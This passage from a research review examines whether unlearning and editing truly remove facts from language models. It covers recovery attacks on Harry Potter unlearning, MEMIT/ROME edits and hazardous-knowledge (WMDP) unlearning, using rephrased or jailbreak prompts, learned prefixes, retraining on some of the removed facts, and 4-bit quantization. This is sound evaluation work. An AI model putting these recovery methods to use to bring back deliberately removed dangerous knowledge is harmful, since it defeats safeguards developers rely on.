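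The target in the last row made the old answer nearly disappear from the logit lens's list, but rephrased questions still brought it back in 28% of cases. A fact can therefore be missing from the lens's list on one prompt and come back in response to another. Adding rephrasings to the edit didn't help unless the edit was strong enough to damage other knowledge.

MEMIT did worse than ROME. After MEMIT edits towards "dummy" on ZsRE, the lens recovered 89% of the old answers. Patil and colleagues point out that MEMIT's edits were also weaker, which may explain the difference.

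### Questions about the Harry Potter books

Eldan and Russinovich released their Harry Potter model so that others could look for leaks. They had found some themselves, but described them as "wikipedia-level knowledge" that didn't require reading the books. Tests of this model are especially relevant to self-generated targets because its training labels came largely from the original model's predictions.

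Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 questions about the Harry Potter series. They selected 103 to which the original and unlearned models assigned similar probabilities, a sign that unlearning might have failed there. On these questions, the unlearned model's answers had an average word overlap of 0.23 with the reference answers, compared with 0.10 on the rest. Its answers correctly named Hagrid's giant spider as Aragog and described "Alohomora" as a spell that unlocks doors, but attributed the spell to a series called "Magic for Good".

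Some of the correct answers are weak evidence, since any model might guess that a dragon guards treasure, but a model could hardly guess the name Aragog. Shi and colleagues also gave the model the first 200 words of passages they had selected in a similar way. About 5% of its continuations closely resembled the original story.

The familiarity score that Eldan and Russinovich used had largely missed this knowledge. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) suggest that this happened because the score rises when text contains terms from the Harry Potter world, which the training had taught the model to avoid. On trivia questions, the unlearned model did about as well as the original, and better when the answers were short. Simple classifiers could also recover the correct answers to easy questions from its hidden states as accurately as from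 the original model's.

The unlearning did have some lasting effect. Familiarity remained below the original model's in Spanish and Russian, and when prompts used known jailbreaks. However, the model also became less familiar with related subjects such as English mythology and the making of the films.

To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, later used automatically generated prompts to draw details about the series from other models that had seemed successfully unlearned. Rewording prompts also brought back some answers in the tests of DUET and in Li and colleagues' tests of model editors.

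### A learned prompt

In November 2026, Baser and colleagues published *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, an audit of edited models that tested whether a single prompt could bring back many facts. They left the weights unchanged and trained a *prefix*, a series of 16 vectors that the model processes before the question.

The audit covered GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, each edited with MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and CoME. For each combination, the researchers trained one prefix on 1,000 edited CounterFact facts to make the model prefer the old answers, then tested it on 1,000 other edited facts. With the prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 80.07% of cases on average. The shared mask of Holmov and colleagues reached about 73% in the same test.

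The prefix can't have stored the answers to the test facts, because those facts were not in the training set, but like the mask it might have learned to favour common answers. Prefixes also worked on models edited with a different method, scoring about 79% on average. All five editors used MEMIT's calculation of keys and values and changed the same layers, which makes this result less surprising.

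In the control on unedited models, the prefixes raised the average share of correct answers from 35.8% to 55.1%, which shows that they do more than undo edits. The share of replies that began with the correct answer rose more, from 21.1% to 50.9%, so part of the effect is that the model answers more directly. Like the mask tests, these tests had no control with facts that the model had never learned.

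As with the masks, the 80% figure includes matches with predictions that the unedited model got wrong. The edits had succeeded on only 85% to 97% of the test facts, depending on the model and editor, so some of the matches may come from edits that never worked.

Two of the results are hard to reconcile. In the unedited Llama 3, the prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the share of replies that began with the correct answer from 29.1% to 71.8%, so it must have changed the start of about four in ten replies. In the edited model, the same prefix reportedly restored the unedited model's top prediction in 84% of cases. Both results could be true only if the prefix affected the two models quite differently, but Baser and colleagues found that the models' hidden states were almost identical when both had the prefix. The results would be easier to reconcile if the 84% came from comparing the edited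 and unedited models with the prefix added to both. The score would then measure how well the prefix cancels the edit, not whether it restores the answer the unedited model gives without the prefix.

For a key $k$, MEMIT's change to the weights, $\Delta$, adds $\Delta k$ to the edited layer's output. The researchers found that the prefix altered the keys so that the total size of $\Delta k$ over the edited layers fell by between 64% and 87%. The old answer then became more likely in the later layers, at about the same point as in the unedited model. This suggests that the prefix bypasses much of the edit, so the original weights produce the answer. But $\Delta k$ shrank by a similar amount for the facts that did not return, so bypassing the edit isn't always enough to bring a fact back.

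When the prefix was limited to ordinary text, the average recovery rate was 49.0%. Someone who can only type prompts could use such a prefix, but finding it required access to the weights and a collection of old answers.

*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, which requires the altered model's weights but no training and no copy of the original model. The attack found the earlier answer within five guesses in 74.5% of cases across six editing and unlearning methods.

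### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can also use a fact it doesn't store if the prompt provides it. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that has perfectly unlearned what a tiger is but retains the concepts of cats, size and stripes, which it needs for other animals. If a prompt describes a tiger as a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. A model that had never learned about tigers could do the same, so this doesn't show that any knowledge survived unlearning.

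Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even perfect unlearning can't keep a model from helping with dangerous tasks, and that developers also need to filter prompts and replies. They argue this without experiments and explicitly exclude unlearning for privacy. Someone can explain a dangerous concept using ordinary chemistry, whereas a stranger's email address can't be worked out from general knowledge.

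Recovery tests can be hard to interpret when the prompt contains related information. Lynch and colleagues gave the Harry Potter model either a summary or the opening lines of the first book, and its familiarity score rose. They were looking for knowledge that these texts didn't contain, but the model may have reused names and themes from them. Giving the same prompts to a model not trained on the books would show how much of the increase came from the prompt.

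### Retraining on some of the removed facts

Further training raises the same problem. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, and its familiarity score was then close to the original model's. The training may have revived suppressed knowledge or taught the model about the books again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate these two explanations. They start from an exact definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

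$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should look no different.

Nobody can calculate this for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it through retraining. They make the model unlearn a set of independent facts, then retrain it on four fifths of them (628 questions) and test it on the remaining 157. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so the retraining can't teach the model the test answers, but it can undo a general suppression of such facts. If accuracy on the test questions rises, the weights must still have held the answers.

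To measure how much returns, they compare the unlearned model with the original after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{test accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{test accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. The pretrained facts were dates of 20th-century events, general knowledge from MMLU and hazardous knowledge from WMDP. When unlearning left other abilities largely intact, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. The multiple-choice format slightly inflates this figure. If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the recovery rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has regained only 83% of the original's lead over random guessing.

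Two controls support the test. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. It reached at most 31.2% on the test questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so retraining on some birth years teaches a model little about the others. They also built a model certain to have hidden knowledge by teaching it birth years in the first half of its layers and then unlearning some of them in the second half only. Unlearning reduced accuracy on those birth years to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

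When Deeb and Roger taught Llama 3 the invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them normally, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. Guessing alone would give a rate of at least 25%, so the first two methods seem to have removed most of what fine-tuning had added. TOFU and PISTOL also use invented facts, so methods that do well on these benchmarks may do much worse on knowledge from pretraining. But Deeb and Roger used only one fine-tuned dataset, so this difference between fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge may not hold for others.

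Increasing the strength of unlearning with RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25% did not stop retraining from bringing back many of the removed dates. A model can therefore lose much of its usefulness and still store the facts it was supposed to forget.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts are gone, however. If a method hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some of them might not bring back the others.

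### Edits that fade without the old answer returning

Results from ordinary fine-tuning are less pessimistic. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited 50 facts that GPT-2 XL knew and then fine-tuned the model on tasks such as classifying film reviews. They removed any training text that contained keywords from the edited facts. The edits generally weakened more than the model's original knowledge did, but when the new answer disappeared, the old one seldom returned.

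For example, the original model's top answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 was Microsoft, with a probability of 0.258. After a ROME edit, the probability of Apple was 0.992. Two passes of fine-tuning on web text removed Apple from the top three answers but did not bring Microsoft back into them. The top three were then Intel (0.247), Nokia (0.147) and Google (0.08). Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing the previous knowledge.

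This is evidence against the simplest account of suppression, in which the old answer returns as soon as the edit weakens. It doesn't show that the old answer is gone, because a weakened edit may still suppress "Microsoft" even when it no longer produces "Apple". Wen and Zhang also fine-tuned on unrelated material, which didn't train the model to bring back old answers, whereas Deeb and Roger retrained on facts that the unlearning had covered. A more direct test would be to retrain the model on the true answers to some of the edited questions and then test it on the others.

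### Storing the weights less precisely

Developers often *quantize* a model before they deploy it, which means that they round its weights to a small set of values to save memory. With $N$ bits per weight, a simple version is

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $s$ is the distance between neighbouring values. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.32 to 0.34. With 4 bits, the step is 0.1 and both numbers round to 0.3, so rounding wipes out the change. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625 and the two numbers stay distinct.

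Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding a model's weights to lower precision can undo unlearning. They tested gradient ascent and NPO on news articles and the Harry Potter books, with and without protection for the knowledge the models should keep. With protection, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The researchers attribute this to the small learning rates and the protection, which keep the weights so close to the original ones that the two models are almost the same after rounding.

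Unlike a trained mask or prefix, rounding follows a fixed rule that contains no information about the forgotten text, so any answer that returns must have been in the unlearned weights. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) adds a control, a model retrained without the forgotten data. The table shows one of the paper's four measures of how much forgotten text a model retains, where lower is better. MASC is the paper's own method.

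| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.7 | 94.0 |
| Retrained without the data | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| NPO with a retain penalty | 0.0 | 49.2 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 71.3 |
| RMU | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| MASC | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Rounding hardly affected the retrained model, so the large increases for NPO and SimNPO came from knowledge those models still held. RMU's score fell, which shows that rounding doesn't always bring knowledge back. In Deeb and Roger's tests, however, further training revived knowledge that RMU had hidden. MASC's scores rose by about 5 and 9 points on two of the other measures.

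*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that 8-bit models generally stayed closer to their full-precision versions than 4-bit models did. Plain gradient ascent appeared to withstand rounding to 4 bits only because it had already badly damaged the model.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using larger learning rates only on the parts of the model most closely linked to the forgotten data. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) tested this remedy, known as SURE. It reduced a 4-bit model's verbatim recall of the Harry Potter books from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score for retained knowledge also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. The paper reports that its own method, which changes the training so that small shifts in the weights matter less, led to less recovery of forgotten knowledge without such a loss. *KUDA* (2026),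 which alters the model's internal representations, found no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits, although the 4-bit models lost some general ability.

These experiments used unlearning methods that make small changes to many weights. ROME makes a large change to one layer, so rounding may be less likely to undo it.

### Training a new model on the unlearned one's output

The methods in these tests start from weights that contain the fact and try to remove or block it. *Distillation into fresh weights* instead trains a new model, with random initial weights, to imitate the unlearned model's output. If that output never reveals a suppressed fact, the new model cannot learn it. DUET and the other prompted-teacher methods don't have this advantage, because their students start with the original weights.

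The new model can still learn anything the unlearned model leaks. If the unlearned model gives "basketball" a small but unusual probability whenever a prompt mentions Michael Jordan, the new model may copy that. The training prompts must also cover everything the new model should know, since it starts with no knowledge.

The main drawback is that a student starting from random weights has to relearn the language and all the retained facts, which takes training closer in scale to pretraining than to the brief fine-tuning that unlearning usually needs. This could be worthwhile for dangerous knowledge that a developer removes once before releasing a model, but not for a steady stream of individual privacy requests.

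### Self-written refusals and merged queries

None of these recovery studies tested refusals that the model wrote itself or edits that merged several questions, and there seems to be no published test of either. Patil and colleagues used fixed replacement strings, and the Harry Potter model learned generic predictions instead of refusals. Li and colleagues asked rephrased questions after both kinds of edit, but they didn't try to recover answers through a learned prompt, further training or lower precision.

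Merged queries share one refusal, so retraining on the true answers to some of them could weaken that refusal for the rest. Self-written refusals vary from question to question, so the same retraining might recover fewer of the other answers. If so, a low recovery rate would not show whether the facts are gone or each is just hidden behind its own refusal.

Unlearning with self-generated targets might also be easier to undo by rounding the weights. Mekala and colleagues argue that targets close to the model's usual output need smaller changes to the weights. If so, rounding to 4 bits is more likely to erase those changes.
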